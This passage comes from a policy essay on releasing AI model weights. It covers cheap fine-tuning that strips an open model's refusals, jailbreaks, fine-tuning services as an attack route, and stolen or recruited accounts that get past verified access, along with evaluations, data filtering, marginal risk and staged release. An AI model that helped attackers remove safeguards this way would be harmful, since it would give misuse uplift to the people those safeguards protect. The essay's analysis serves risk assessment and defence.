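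The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which more training on hacking didn't fix.

OpenAI based its decision to release the weights on two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

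A million-dollar attacker is relevant to a study of help for novices because a wealthy group could share its fine-tuned model with them. The study therefore estimates the greatest uplift the weights could provide. The much cheaper attacks that only remove refusals determine how many people could use the abilities the model already has. A developer needs both figures, because the uplift affects *u* and the number of people affects *s*.

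The other open models in the comparison did not get the same fine-tuning, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But it may have understated what the fine-tuned model could do, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

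That filtering may not have mattered much. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology text in several datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction. Halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict the more promising results of *Deep Ignorance*.

The results are also specific to one model and one date. By July 2026, AISI had found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading hosted model from that February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, made the same comparison. A developer releasing an open model of that quality can't rely on OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning for hacking added little.

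Thinking Machines also tested a worst-case version of its open-weight model Inkling, and had four outside organisations examine the model before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing harmful abilities easier to use, for example by being easy to customise. This check is useful because a model no more capable than its rivals can still lower the cost of the cheapest path to misuse.

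### Removing the ability instead of the refusals

Since attackers can remove an open model's refusals, some developers try to make the model itself less capable of harm. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot found the model's hacking ability grew as an unintended by-product of broad training that included some security material.

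Moonshot tested the effect of the removal using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Maier notes that the released version was still substantially better than the previous model, Kimi K3.

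Removing the data therefore cut the score by about a tenth. If the uplift to attackers were proportional to this score, expected harm would fall by about a tenth too. The new release would still give attackers more help than Kimi K3 did.

One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept most of what Kimi K3 had learned about security. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the data from the beginning. Programming and hacking also overlap more than, say, programming and virology, which makes it harder to remove one and keep the other.

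The test also doesn't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning. Material about software security is much easier to find than documents about dangerous biology, so restoring the ability would probably cost less than the tens of thousands of dollars that O'Brien's team suggested for biology.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro less capable than hosted models that had been public for at least three months. Comparing an open model with hosted models is a weaker test than OpenAI's comparison with other open models, because a hosted model with strong safeguards gives most attackers little help. An open model could be less capable than the best hosted model and still give attackers much more help than they had before.

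### Do current rules consider what attackers have?

Release rules mostly describe what a model can do, and few specify an attacker's time or money. Developers' own frameworks come closest. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies that the attacker is a novice, but not their budget or time. Moonshot's stated aim compares models and doesn't mention attackers.

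The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by their capabilities and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, developers should test a model with at least as much skill at drawing out its abilities as the relevant attackers would have. They should also build safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. For theft, they have to name the types of attacker they intend to stop. The Code therefore takes attackers' abilities into account but doesn't set a threshold in hours or dollars.

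Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). It could use an evaluation to ask for the cheapest known attack on a model, which would make the Code's general requirements easier to check.

The American arrangement is harder to judge. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare argues that the government created a licensing system in practice, because it has also used export controls to force the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information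 about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government's tests assume a particular kind of attacker.

Draft guidance from NIST recognises that misuse depends partly on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints. China's draft export controls, proposed in October 2026, would instead apply to types of technology, whatever the attacker's resources. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities.

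Regulators could fill this gap without setting a single limit for every model. They could ask developers to report, for each planned form of release, the cheapest known way to get harmful help from the model, which attackers could afford it, and the date of the test. An outside tester who found a cheaper way could then challenge a specific claim.

### The argument over marginal risk

Whether to release a model's weights depends partly on what attackers would use otherwise. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology such as closed models and search engines. They propose that anyone who warns of a danger should describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of added risk, how easy that risk is to defend against,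 and their assumptions. They applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the evidence was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

In its comments on NIST's guidance, CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, similarly urged developers to base release decisions on marginal risk. Marginal risk enters the decision rule through *u*. Suppose the attackers in the invented example already have access to a comparable open model, which cuts every uplift figure by nine-tenths. Publishing the weights would then add $4.3 million of expected harm a year instead of $43 million.

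Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. AISI mentions that organisations can run an open model without sending data to its developer and rely on it not to change. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that communities with few resources can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

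In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) thinks wide access favours defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. Saxe also notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming attackers' operations.

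The argument is weaker for amateur attackers than for experts, because amateurs gain an ability they didn't have. More defenders also help only if they install fixes in time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that left incident responders overstretched. This shows that defenders can have trouble keeping up, but it isn't clear evidence against open models, since a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first.

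Benefits, like risks, should be measured by what the weights add beyond the hosted model. A defender who could do the same work with the hosted model gains little from the weights, so that work shouldn't count in favour of publishing them. In the original example, open weights lead to 4.3 more successful attacks a year than the hosted service. To offset this, they would need to help defenders prevent at least 4.3 more attacks of the same size each year than the service would, or provide other benefits of equal value.

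Marginal risk can also be misleading over a series of releases. If each of ten open models adds 10% to the existing risk, every developer can describe its own contribution as small, but total risk ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start. Bengio and colleagues warn about this effect, and so do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend considering absolute risk as well. Thinking Machines likewise considers it important, but not sufficient, to find that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities.

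A mistake about marginal risk is also harder to correct for open weights. If a hosted model turns out to be more useful to attackers than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter or suspend the model. Neither is possible once the weights are public, so a developer who is equally uncertain about the risk of both forms of release has reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing the weights.

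Keeping a model's weights private may achieve little if attackers can switch to an equally good model that they can download. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not get as far. An attacker who needs only what the open models can do has no reason to pay more and risk a ban.

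A rule based on marginal risk would put most of the burden on whichever developer has the most capable open model. Its release raises the capability available to every attacker, while a weaker open model released the next day changes almost nothing. That is reasonable for safety, but companies could avoid the burden by releasing equally capable models at about the same time, unless they all had to count one another's planned releases.

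### Options between hosted and open

Developers have options besides offering a fully public service or publishing everything, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against treating the decision as a choice between those two. The table compares several options by what a new attacker would need and whether the developer could reverse the decision.

| Form of release | Cheapest likely path for an attacker | Can the developer reverse it? |
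|---|---|---|
| Hosted, verified users only | Getting approved or taking over an approved account, then a jailbreak if safeguards remain | Yes |
| Hosted, open to everyone | A jailbreak | Yes |
| Hosted with fine-tuning | A jailbreak or examples that pass the provider's checks | Yes |
| Open-weight, dangerous data removed | Collecting the missing material and fine-tuning | No |
| Open-weight, no data removed | Downloading an edited copy or making one | No |

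Verified access lets a developer offer defenders abilities that it considers too dangerous for the public. OpenAI released its Astra model broadly but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos 5. Verified access reduces how many people can try an attack and the chance that they can do so anonymously.

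However, an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do, and criminals can steal accounts or recruit an approved user. Verification also tends to favour large organisations with established security teams. The maintainer of a small open-source project may need the model just as much but have more trouble getting approved. Saxe would rather give all defenders access to the best hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, because attackers are unlikely to rely on a monitored service.

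Fine-tuning services give researchers and businesses some of the flexibility of open weights, and the provider can still shut a model down. But they need particular care because they also add a way to attack a model that may be easier than jailbreaking a well-guarded one, as the discovery scores suggest. A developer could limit fine-tuning to verified customers or to weaker models, which would keep some of the benefit without opening this attack to everyone.

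In a staged release, the developer starts with restricted access and widens it as evidence accumulates. Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Its possible early steps include monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. During the early stages, testers can look for cheaper attacks while the developer can still respond, and defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an unrestricted copy.

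These stages also have to be short enough to be useful. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. If that gap persists and a developer takes a year to stage the release of a leading model, attackers will probably have downloaded a similar one from somebody else by then.
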